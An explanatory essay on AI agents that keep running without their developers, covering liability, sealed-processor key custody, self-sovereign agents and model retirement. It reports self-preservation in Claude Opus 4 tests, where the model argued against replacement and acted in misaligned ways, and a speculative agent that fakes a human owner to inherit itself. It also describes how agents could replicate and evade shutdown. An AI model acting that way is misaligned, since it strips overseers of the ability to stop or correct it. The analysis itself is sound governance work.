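*The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) reports that Greek, Roman and Germanic law sometimes held ships, slaves and animals legally liable. It also reports that US law offers precedents for treating corporations and ships as persons.

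A simpler rule would require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues consider this insufficient because the sponsor may die or hide behind anonymous companies. Even a sponsor who can be found may argue that the agent's particular decision was neither foreseeable nor under their control. A legal guardian with a duty to manage the agent's affairs could disappear in the same way.

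The comparison with ships is weaker when it comes to seizing assets. A ship is in one place and is usually worth a lot, so its owner has a strong reason to appear in court. An agent can copy itself to another server and get new credentials, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, and it may own almost nothing. If an agent with $2,000 causes $50,000 of damage, seizing all its money leaves the victim $48,000 short. Whether a court can seize the money at all depends on who controls the key to it.

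Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest several supporting measures. Agents could be required to register before doing business, with money or insurance set aside to pay for damage. They compare this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner gave a slave to do business with and that limited the owner's liability. A registrar could verify the operator's identity and the agent's code. Companies that supply the underlying models could refuse to serve an agent whose registration a court had cancelled. They also describe letting an agent operate only while others accept a duty to supervise it, with supervisors who fail in that duty facing penalties too. No trial has shown that these proposals would work.

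An agent may not need a new law to obtain some form of legal personhood. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes law professor Shawn Bayern's argument that someone can confer this status on an algorithm by putting it in control of a limited liability company. A victim could then sue the company, but would get no compensation if the company had no assets or insurance.

Critics object that AI personhood would let people escape blame. A bioethicist writing in Truthdig calls this "responsibility laundering", because an owner could blame the agent. He argues that an agent can express regret but cannot truly bear a punishment or repair the damage. He adds that some US states are drafting laws to prohibit AI personhood.

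He proposes instead that every agent have a publicly named person behind it and a written limit on what it may do, to whom and with what data. That person would remain answerable even if the agent exceeded the limit, and a record would connect each action to them. This would have helped Shambaugh identify MJ Rathbun's operator, but it doesn't resolve the case that worries Leibo and colleagues, in which the named person has died and the agent keeps running.

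The two proposals are more similar than they look, because Leibo and colleagues would still pursue a responsible operator if one can be found. They would treat the agent itself as the defendant when nobody can identify an owner. This reduces the risk of responsibility laundering but doesn't remove it, since an owner who expects to be sued would have a reason to become hard to find.

Much of the practical benefit comes from the registration and the insurance, and the law could require both without making the agent a person. It could require every agent that can spend money or sign contracts to have a named owner and an insurance policy that still covers claims after the owner dies. The victim would claim against the owner first, and against the insurer if the owner had gone. An unregistered agent would still escape the scheme unless the companies that supply its servers and models refused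 to deal with it.

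## What if the AI system holds its own keys?

An agent can hold a private key that no person has, not even its creator. In that case, neither the creator nor an heir or liquidator can spend the agent's money or post from its accounts. Other people may still be able to stop the agent, because it runs on someone's machine, usually gets its answers from someone's model, and costs money to run.

### How a processor keeps a key from its owner

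A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor. The machine's owner, its administrators and its other programs cannot read what is inside. If a program creates a private key there and never sends it out, nobody else can use the key.

Cryptocurrency suits an AI system that holds its own keys well. A blockchain, a record of payments kept jointly by many independent computers, accepts any payment with a valid signature and doesn't check who made it. Whoever can sign with the private key controls the money in the matching account, or wallet. A bank, however, checks its customers' identities and can issue a new password to one who has lost the old one.

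Outsiders need proof that the creator didn't keep a copy of the key. The processor provides this proof through remote attestation. It issues a statement that includes a hash of the sealed program, and the chip maker's signature shows that the statement came from a genuine processor. Anyone can compare this hash with one computed from the published code. If they match, and the code has no way to reveal the key, the creator doesn't have it.

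The creator can't secretly replace the program either, because a changed program has a different hash. But the creator chooses the original program and can include a stop command, an expiry date or a way to recover the key. A creator who leaves these out may be unable to add them later. The proof also depends on the chip. A flaw that let someone read its sealed part would give them the agent's money and accounts.

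### The TEE_HEE experiment

Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an experiment in which the AI company and a team from Teleport and Flashbots gave an agent sole control of an account on the social network X and of a cryptocurrency wallet. Nous Research dates the release to October 29, 2024. The team wanted readers to be able to tell whether a model or a person had written a post. Readers couldn't tell with earlier AI personalities on X, because people held the passwords to those accounts.

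The agent, TEE_HEE, ran in a sealed environment on an Intel processor. Its program generated new passwords for the X account and the linked email address, and closed the other ways a person could get back in. The processor then issued an attestation that included the account's name. The agent posted every 30 minutes. After seven days, the program was to reveal the passwords to the team's administrator, who could recover the account or pass it on.

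During that week, the team could not post as TEE_HEE or delete its posts, but they could switch it off, since it ran on a single machine. X could also have suspended the account. The agent accessed its model through OpenRouter, an outside service, and Nous Research acknowledges that it had to trust OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. If OpenRouter had returned different text, the agent might have posted it under its own name, even though only the agent held the account's password.

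The builders' description explains the design, but it isn't an independent test of whether anyone could have broken in. The seven-day limit made the experiment much safer because control would return to a person without the agent having to agree. But this depended on somebody being there to take over. If the administrator had left during the week, the passwords would have ended up in a log that nobody was reading.

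### Spore.fun

In a longer experiment, Spore.fun, agents had their own money and could reproduce. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which offers computing in sealed processors, launched it on December 25, 2024. Each agent held its own keys, issued a cryptocurrency and promoted it on X. Money from the coin paid for the agent's computing. An agent whose coin reached a total market value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly altered settings. One that failed to do so within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself.

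In *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong examined blockchain records, interviewed the developers twice and collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made between January and April 2025. More than 16,000 of these were replies to other accounts. The original agent had 13 descendants: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. All 13 were gone when Hu and Rong wrote their study, but the original was still running, with $114,072.45 in its wallet on May 18, 2025.

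Automated traders watched for the launch of a new agent's coin and bought the initial supply before ordinary buyers could. The developers changed the launch procedure twice to protect later generations. Other people found they could influence an agent's behaviour without access to its keys. They repeated an insult until it filled the agent's memory and the agent began to use it.

The experiment's motto was that only AI should create AI, yet its developers kept a kill switch that could end any agent. Hu and Rong also point to X's power over the agents. X limits how often accounts may post, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. The sealed processors protected the agents' keys, but the developers and X could each have ended or crippled the experiment.

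The agents' income is also weak evidence that an agent can support itself by doing useful work. Traders were speculating on the coins, partly because the experiment was novel. A second group of agents might find far fewer buyers.

### What makes an agent self-sovereign

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources. It must also be able to plan, decide and act through digital interfaces without people's continuing participation. The definition has four parts:

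- operational independence: the agent can do its tasks without a person overseeing them as they happen
- resource autonomy: it can obtain and spend enough money or computing to keep running without a fixed human sponsor
- persistence: it can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down
- adaptive capability: it can change its methods when its surroundings change.

A sealed key supplies only part of this. TEE_HEE had sole custody of its password but would have stopped if someone had unplugged one machine. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence, which differ mainly in what it would take to stop the agent:

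| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with accounts, computers and money from a sponsor | Ending the program or revoking its credentials |
| 2 | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | Shutting down its host, however much money it has |
| 3 | Also start copies of itself on other hosts | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
| 4 | Also change its own methods and code in response to obstacles | Coordinated action by many parties, if that succeeds |

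Spore.fun's surviving agent was arguably at level 2 while its coin did well. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no agent had reached level 4, though they expect agents could do so soon.

### How long the money lasts

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue is at least equal to its operating cost:

*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*.

*R* is revenue over some period, such as a day, and *E*[*R*] is its expected value, or average. *C* is the cost over the same period, including model use, outside tools, server and storage rental, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

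Suppose an agent writes short product descriptions for online shops. Each day it spends $20 on its model, $3 on tools, $8 on a server, $1 on fees and $2 on failed attempts, a total of $34. It earns $28 a day. Its creator leaves with $600 in the agent's wallet. The agent loses $6 a day, so it can run for

$600 ÷ ($34 − $28) = 100 days.

The agent always pays its suppliers on time, so they have no reason to notice that its creator has gone. If the shops stopped buying on the first day, the agent would last only 17 full days. Anyone who knows the wallet's public address can send money to keep the agent running longer, and $60 pays for another ten days.

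An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money. Suppose the agent's revenue rises to an average of $34 a day, but each day its balance goes up or down by $10 with equal probability. It is certain to run out eventually, although this could take a very long time. If the balance instead rises on 55% of days, an agent that starts with $600 will almost certainly never run out, but one that starts with $50 still has about a 37% chance of doing so.

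An agent can also outlast its creator without earning anything. At $34 a day, the $114,072 in the Spore.fun agent's wallet would last more than nine years if the agent could spend it at its stated value. That is doubtful for any part held in the agent's own coin, because selling a large amount would lower the price. A rich creator could avoid this problem by leaving the agent a more stable currency.

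### Can an agent earn its living?

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement, to a standard that a paying client would accept. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5%, the best result when the index was first released. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

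These rates give a rough estimate of what an agent could earn. The index contains 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An agent with a 15.8% chance of being paid $600 would earn an average of about $95 per attempt. The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, so an agent that used the whole budget would lose about $55 on average. Opus 4.8 had a $50 limit and would earn an average of $49.80, so it would almost break even if it spent the full amount.

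The true result could be better or worse. The Center set the limits so that few projects would reach them, and actual costs were therefore often lower, but the successful projects may have been cheaper than average. The agent is also given its assignments in the test, whereas a freelancer has to find clients and persuade them to come back. That would be hard for an agent that failed five times out of six, because it would soon have bad reviews.

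The Center has not yet published scores for the newest models. Some of them appear in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks drawn from long professional workflows. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. These tasks differ from the freelance projects, so the results can't be used to estimate income, but they suggest 15.8% will not remain the best freelance score for long.

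Easier work pays less. Qu and colleagues cite a man who reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which is about ten cents a post, or $28.50 a day. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $24 a day. That would leave the agent about $4.50 a day for everything else. It might just survive, but one week's earnings are little evidence of what it could earn in a year, especially if other agents began publishing similar posts.

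Agents that try to earn money on the open internet have run into this kind of trouble. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) built agents with memory, tools and payments, and made their continued operation depend on a budget. According to the logs, mass posting drew little response, someone dismissed the posts as "slop", and the agents found their ways of making money blocked.

### How near is an agent that nobody can switch off?

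Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that self-sovereign agents are inevitable and that the best current models may already have the necessary abilities. He has met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release such agents. Some creators would therefore have a motive, though their agents might not survive.

The most serious recent incident was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 by OpenAI's agents, which were not self-sovereign. They kept running on OpenAI's own computers during the break-in. Ball, who calls them rogue but not sovereign, points out that they did not copy their weights or try to obtain other computers. If everything else had failed, someone at OpenAI could have found the machines and cut the power.

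The number of registered agents is a poor measure of how close agents are to independence. ERC-8004, a standard for giving agents an identity on a blockchain, had more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains by May 13, 2026, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). Nobody knew how many of these belonged to working agents, let alone to agents without an owner.

Since at least 2024, it has been possible for an AI agent to be the only holder of a key, and an agent given enough money could probably run for years if its suppliers kept serving it. Agents look close to being able to support themselves through ordinary work on the cheapest tasks, but nobody has shown one doing so for long. There is even less evidence that an agent could keep running if its host, model supplier and payment services all tried to stop it. The first agents to outlast their creators will therefore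 probably do so because they have money and nobody objects.

### Agents whose owners die

In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) consider what might happen to an agent with its own wallet after its owner dies. Hu also co-wrote the Spore.fun study. The work is speculative design. The two invented a technical standard from the future and then looked for ways to defeat it, with help from language models in both steps. This method can reveal weaknesses in an idea, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of the events are.

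Hu and Fangting argue that because a blockchain can't distinguish a dead owner's wallet from a sleeping owner's, the agent goes on trading and paying its bills after its owner dies. Nobody notices if its behaviour changes, and over time the agents that remain are those whose behaviour brings in money, whatever their owners wanted. Hu and Fangting call these agents "feral", like domestic animals that have gone wild. In their account, only running out of money can stop such an agent, and anyone can revive it decades later by sending it more.

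That last claim is too strong for most agents that use language models. The wallet may last as long as the blockchain does, but the model and the agent's program run on rented machines. If the host deletes the program and the only copy of the key, sending money to the wallet will not bring the agent back.

The invented standard, ERC-42424, dated February 20, 2035, requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner dies, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans elect a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a body that manages ownerless agents for everyone. A real standard, ERC-7878, already lets people leave their digital tokens to an heir after an announced death and a waiting period. Unlike a token, an agent would keep doing business during the wait.

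Hu and Fangting first criticize the proof of death. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over her agents. Someone who held a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the profits. Worst of all, a system that automatically gives an heir a valuable agent when its owner dies gives the heir a reason to kill the owner.

Their stronger standard requires several independent witnesses, who stand to lose money if they lie, to confirm a death. It also gives the supposedly dead owner time to object and delays every transfer. These changes help, but they bring back the notaries and courts that blockchains were meant to make unnecessary. Better checks on who is human also make a convincing false identity more valuable.

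In the final attack, the agent sets up a fictitious human owner whose paperwork passes every check, and names an heir that it also controls. When its real owner dies, the agent in effect inherits itself. Even if the test of whether the owner is human were stricter, an agent that learned to pass it could do the same again. Hu and Fangting conclude that this contest between tests and agents has no natural end. They also acknowledge that following the standard is voluntary on a blockchain that anyone may use, so a creator can release an agent that ignores it.

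The simpler failure is more pressing because, unlike self-inheritance, it doesn't require an agent that can deceive a registry and has a reason to. Hu and Fangting leave open whether a rule that binds only those willing to follow it is futile. It probably isn't, because most people who deploy a trading agent would rather leave it to their children than have it run out of control, and a standard would give them an easy way to pass it on.

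A creator could avoid the need for proof of death by building a lease into the sealed program, so that the agent stops unless a person keeps renewing it. Nobody would then acquire the agent by faking or causing a death. The lease, too, works only if the creator chooses to include it.

### Who could refuse service?

Even if nobody can take an agent's key, companies can refuse to deal with the agent. Hu and Rong name social platforms, domain registrars and trading venues among those with this power. Hu and Fangting add the issuers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency, and compare such refusals to quarantine. The main possibilities are:

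| Party | What its refusal would do | Why that may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Stop the copy on its machines | A copy may exist on another host |
| Model supplier | Leave the agent without answers | Another supplier may accept it, and an agent that runs downloaded weights needs none |
| Chip maker | End its assurance that the key is sealed | The program may keep running |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the agent's balance in that currency | The agent may hold a currency that has no issuer |
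| Trading venue | Prevent the agent from selling its coins there | Other venues may accept them |
| Social platform or domain registrar | Cut the agent off from its audience or web address | The agent can still run and spend money |

No single company can close an agent's wallet on a large blockchain. Hu and Fangting recall that stopping The DAO, a program on Ethereum, required a disputed change to the entire network in 2016. Users are unlikely to agree to a similar change to stop an agent that writes product descriptions.

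If only one supplier refuses to serve an agent, the agent may keep running without being able to do its job. Suppose the supplier of the model refuses the product-description agent on day 10, when it has $540 left. If the agent can't find another supplier, it earns nothing, but its program may go on paying $8 a day for the server. It could hold its keys and any customers' files for another 67 days.

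A company also has to know which customer to refuse. Sealing the processor makes this harder, because it hides the program's activity from the host as well as from the creator. The host can still shut down the whole machine, but it may not be able to tell a feral agent from a hospital's confidential research. Someone who has seen the agent's posts or payments might first have to identify the agent to the host.

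Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies, platforms and governments would affect how common self-sovereign agents are but could not prevent them from existing, because an agent could spread its work across providers and countries. That may be true of the most capable agents. But when an agent depends on its savings to keep running, refusal by some suppliers can still be effective because it raises the agent's costs. If the product-description agent had to use suppliers that charged $40 a day instead of $34, its losses would double and its $600 would last 50 days instead of 100.

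In Hyperdimensional, Ball proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier, similar to the registration that Leibo and colleagues suggest, so that companies could refuse to deal with agents that commit crimes. He opposes a ban on all self-sovereign agents, because agents that could not do lawful business might turn to crime. He says that nobody is close to building the identification system, and it would face the false-owner problem that Hu and Fangting describe. He would allow people to speak anonymously online but not to rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. That check would apply to a capable agent's largest expense, but an agent that can run on an $8 server might never be subject to it.

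## Should an AI system be allowed to continue without its developer?

A company that can refuse to serve an unowned agent still has to decide whether it should. A laboratory with an old model faces a similar decision, and so does a parent whose child's robot has outlived its maker. People who disagree about such cases may be thinking of different things, because an AI system can continue in at least four ways:

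- Someone stores the weights, but nobody runs them.
- A few approved researchers run the model to study it, and nobody else relies on its answers.
- A company or a volunteer serves the model to the public, and some of the people who talk to it follow its advice.
- An agent keeps acting by itself, for example by spending money, sending messages or changing records.

Letting an AI system act as an agent usually puts other people at more risk than storing its file. A stored file can't harm anyone unless somebody runs it, whereas an agent can do damage while nobody is watching. A reason that justifies keeping the file may therefore not justify letting an agent use it.

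### The argument for stopping by default

The argument for stopping a system when its developer leaves has four premises:

1. A system that keeps running will sooner or later need correction, because it has flaws or because the world around it changes.
2. If the developer has gone and nobody has taken over, nobody can correct it.
3. The people it harms then have nobody who can end the harm, explain it or pay for it.
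4. It is wrong to expose people to such a risk unless they have agreed to it.

If all four premises are true, someone should stop the system unless a new party takes charge of it. The bioethicist who wrote in Truthdig relies on something like the third when he calls for a named person behind every agent.

Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, gave a related warning in 2024, first in The Atlantic and then in a podcast, Zittrain, Frazier and Patja's *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (2024). He worries most about agents that people can set going and forget. A subscription ends when the customer stops paying, so the customer has a regular reason to reconsider it, and the payments lead back to a person. Someone who prepays for ten years of computing removes both safeguards. Zittrain describes a creator who gives an agent enough money to run "like a cemetery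 plot" and then leaves. In one of his examples, someone pays $500 for an agent to make a particular person miserable wherever they appear online, and the agent continues even if its creator forgets the grudge.

Zittrain compares abandoned agents to space junk, which nobody is responsible for and which creates more junk when it collides. Agents can also cause trouble by meeting one another. He tells of a used book that Michael Eisen found on Amazon for about $2.4 million. Eisen worked out that two sellers were probably using simple pricing programs. One program set its price 1% below its rival's, to be the cheapest. The other set its price about 30% above its rival's, probably because the seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if anyone ordered. With these rounded figures, each round of changes multiplies the price by

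1.30 × 0.99 = 1.287,

so a $20 book passes $2.4 million after 47 rounds. Each program did what its owner wanted, and the absurd price came from leaving the two alone together.

Defenders of continued operation can reply to each premise. Someone who makes pictures at home with Stable Diffusion 1.5 may never need anyone to correct it, so the first premise is weak for a narrow system that affects only its user. The second premise is often only partly true, because an operator may be able to change an agent's instructions or reduce its permissions without the developer. A reply to the third and fourth is that stopping a system can also harm people who have nobody to turn to, such as the families who would have lost their Moxie robots without refunds. The research on companies' forgotten agents measured neglected access more than actual damage, so nobody knows how large the risk is.

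Zittrain answers that last point by saying that new technologies seem to have two phases, one when it is too early to tell and one when it is too late to act. There is no inventory of where people have installed AI models, so he compares them to asbestos, which was useful when builders put it in and hard to find afterwards. His argument is a good reason to require records and limits for new agents now, while that is easy. It is a weaker reason to switch off an old system that people are using, because that would harm them immediately.

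### Zittrain's three remedies

Zittrain proposes remedies short of a ban on agents, the first of which is a duty of loyalty. The law often requires a human agent, such as someone who picks investments for a client, to put the client's interests before their own. Zittrain and the law professor Jack Balkin, who coined the term "information fiduciary", have worked on applying such duties to digital services. An assistant that recommends products would have to choose what suits its user, even if another product paid its maker a commission. This duty would do little about abandoned agents, because it protects the user, who may be dead, and not a stranger the agent harasses.

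As a second remedy, Zittrain suggests that an agent should pause after a certain number of steps until a person restarts it. The idea comes from the internet, where each packet of data carries a "time to live", a limit on how many times routers may pass it on. Routers discard a packet that reaches this limit, because it could otherwise circle forever between badly configured routers.

With a limit of 10,000 steps, an agent that takes 40 steps an hour would pause after 250 hours, or a little over ten days. If a fault made it take 4,000 steps an hour, it would pause after two and a half hours. A lease that expires on a fixed date would let the faulty agent run until then, so a step limit is a useful addition.

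A limit on an agent's steps would be hard to enforce, because the agent runs on a machine its creator chose and the creator could reset the counter. The sender of a packet can't get around its limit this way, because the routers that enforce it belong to other people. An agent's limit would be more reliable if the company that hosts the agent or supplies its model counted the steps. Zittrain also proposes that agents display their limits, so that one allowed a million steps would attract suspicion.

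His third remedy is a label on each message an agent sends, which identifies the sender as an agent and gives a way to reach the person behind it. He compares it to a licence plate, which lets the authorities find a driver without telling every passer-by who she is. To encourage labelling, the law could cap the damages people owe when their labelled agents cause harm. Businesses could treat unlabelled agents with more caution, as a pizzeria might question an anonymous order for a thousand pizzas. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that training agents to behave well is not enough and that people also need outside systems to govern how agents deal with others. Zittrain has since helped organise a closed workshop on such infrastructure at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

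A label that identifies an agent's creator is no use if the creator has died. The step limit covers that case, because the agent would stop and nobody would be likely to restart it. The cap on damages is harder to defend. It gives creators a reason to label their agents, but if the cap were $10,000 and an agent caused $50,000 of damage, the victim would lose $40,000. Compulsory insurance would avoid this, but it would make small, harmless agents more expensive to run.

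### People who depend on a system or have paid for it

Users who have built their work or daily life around a system can argue that it should continue because they relied on it, nothing else does the same job, and losing it would hurt them. The people who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o made this argument. Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one of them, who described the model as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow".

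People's dependence on a system is a strong reason to give them notice, help them move, and keep the old system running alongside the new one for a reasonable time. It is a weaker reason to keep the old system forever, because more people may come to depend on it while it runs. Dependence can also be part of the harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed to respond well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The strength of their protest would then be a poor measure of how much the model helps them.

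Buyers can also argue that someone who paid for a working product should be able to keep using it, and that the maker's financial troubles are not the buyer's fault. This argument is most convincing for an object a family bought outright, such as a robot. A subscription normally buys access for a month or a year, though some ChatGPT subscribers felt that a choice of models was part of what they had paid for.

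Even a buyer with a good claim is entitled only to use what they bought. Buying a system does not oblige volunteers to write security fixes for it or permit the buyer to put other people at risk. A court could reasonably require a closing company to release the software its robots need to work and still let regulators ban a robot that is dangerous to visitors.

### Researchers who need old models

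A claim about how a model behaves can be checked directly only by running that model. If the model is gone, other researchers can't tell whether the original result was a mistake. They also can't compare the model with its successors, which is one of the drawbacks of retirement that Anthropic acknowledges. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* made such a comparison to test the complaint that newer GPT models were colder than GPT-4o, and concluded that empathy was not what had changed.

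In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to sort tens of thousands of social media posts into categories, so anyone repeating that work exactly would need the same model. Wu also reports that in March 2025 OpenAI offered software developers a version of GPT-4o that matched the one in ChatGPT, but removed it on February 17, 2026. Outside researchers can therefore no longer test the exact model that users fought to keep. The newest fixed copy available at the time of Wu's study dated from November 2024.

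A laboratory could keep an old model available without running a public app. It could give approved researchers access for a few weeks a year, which would cost much less than serving everyone. But the laboratory would choose who gets access, and might turn away a researcher who expected to find something embarrassing. An independent archive would be fairer, but it would hold a second copy of the weights that thieves could steal.

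### Models that might have interests of their own

Anthropic says that retiring a model has downsides for users and researchers and may also harm the model's own welfare. It adds that a model that expects to be replaced may behave dangerously.

The welfare argument is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, and retirement might go against those preferences, so a company should take precautions that cost little. Anthropic calls this the most speculative of its four reasons. It interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it, and the model's comments about its retirement were generally neutral.

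The argument also gives less support for keeping a model running than it seems to, because if a model can be harmed, years of answering abusive strangers might be worse for it than storage. Preserving the weights costs little and lets people reconsider if better evidence appears. Anthropic is exploring the more ambitious step of giving past models some concrete means of pursuing their interests. Doing this for an agent without an owner would create a real risk to people for the sake of interests that may not exist.

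Critics object that such treatment humanises models, as The Decoder did over Claude Opus 3's blog. A company that sells access to a model also gains if customers think the model has a character worth preserving. The company may still be sincere, but outsiders can't easily tell. It could reduce this problem by preserving weights without publicity and keeping the interviews for researchers.

The danger Anthropic describes comes from tests in fictional scenarios where Claude Opus 4 faced being taken offline and replaced. The model argued for its continued existence, especially if the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred to do so ethically, but when a scenario left it no ethical option, it engaged in what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". Anthropic wants to train models to respond better and to make real retirements less threatening to them.

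Tests that remove every acceptable option show what a model can do under pressure, but they can't measure how often a real retirement would lead to that behavior. Concessions are also risky, since a laboratory that kept a model running in response to its resistance would let that resistance succeed. The finding is a reason for more caution about letting a system continue without its developer, because a model that may act badly to avoid replacement is a bad choice for an agent that nobody watches.

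### The GPT-4o case

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count. In April 2025, OpenAI updated it, found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew the update.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours. The company restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

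ChatGPT subscribers who chose GPT-4o sometimes got a different model. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now had the qualities users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* told software developers that they could still use the model through the API, where its last versions are due to be shut down in January 2027.

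#### What its defenders wanted

Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, for example calling it a friend, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Some posts did both. One user had named the model Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For that person, moving to another company's chatbot would not have preserved the relationship.

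Many users also objected to having no say. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 16 used it. These are associations between words, and the last figure comes from very few posts. Lai concludes that how a company withdraws a model can matter as much as what replaces it, and suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

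All the posts in Lai's study came from just 381 accounts, and people who disliked GPT-4o or didn't care had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu collected a much larger set, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts with a specific demand, the demand was for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46%, for it to restore or maintain access in 42%, and for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently in only 3.5%. Wu has not yet checked how accurately GPT-4o mini sorted these demands, so small differences between the categories mean little, but the gap between 42% and 3.5% is large. Most of these campaigners seem to have wanted GPT-4o to continue under OpenAI rather than independently.

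#### What the lawsuits allege

Other people say GPT-4o caused serious harm. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI denies responsibility and blames misuse of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). The company says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context.

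In February 2026, ten days before the retirement, the Superior Court of California granted a request to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI (*Order Re*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the suits, describes them as arising from GPT-4o in *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. There were at least 18 by June, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

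The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that ChatGPT made people psychologically dependent through its memory of personal details, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability. Several of these features are close to the qualities that GPT-4o's defenders praised. Some users experienced it as a patient friend, while other users' families describe it as a defective product.

These claims remain unproven. Coordination only puts similar cases before one court. In a separate federal case, brought for the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself, a judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss the suit, ruling that a related case under way in state court was not reason enough to do so. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports no finding on whether the chatbot caused the deaths.

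Most of the alleged harm can't be blamed on the decision to bring GPT-4o back, because much of it happened earlier. The death of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, is an exception. She died on February 12, 2026, the day before the model was retired. Her parents allege that GPT-4o designed a plan for her to stop taking her medication over about 25 days. The plan would have begun in mid-January. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it had since discontinued the model. If the allegation is true, the months of extra access that some users had campaigned for exposed another user to a fatal danger.

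Retiring one model does not end such claims. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes conversations with ChatGPT from January to April 2026, which continued well after GPT-4o was retired. The report doesn't name the model involved.

#### How far the case supports each side

The best evidence for letting a system continue is that many people found the replacements worse and had little time to adjust. The plaintiffs said in court papers that ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so the 0.1% who chose GPT-4o could be hundreds of thousands of people. That percentage may also understate demand, since users without a subscription could not choose GPT-4o.

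The best evidence for stopping by default is that OpenAI repeatedly had to intervene while the model was in use. It withdrew the flattering update and later redirected sensitive conversations, which it could do because it ran the servers. If it had released the weights, as a few campaigners wanted, people could have kept running a flattering version without either protection. One plaintiff, Michael Lines, wants a court to order OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm automatically, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026). OpenAI could apply such an order to the service it hosts, but not to copies running on other people's computers.

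GPT-4o always had a developer. OpenAI could stop it at any time, and the families knew whom to sue. The case therefore can't show what would happen with an abandoned chatbot, but it suggests that a popular one would need someone with more power than its users.

### A conditional answer

The following test is this reference's own synthesis, and none of the works discussed here proposes it in this form. An AI system may continue without its developer if a named party can do four things:

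- It can stop the system, quickly enough to limit the harm. An hour might be soon enough for a chatbot that helps with recipes but far too slow for a trading program.
- It can watch the system, which means seeing enough of its activity to notice a problem and having someone who looks.
- It can repair the system, or at least remove the part that is causing trouble.
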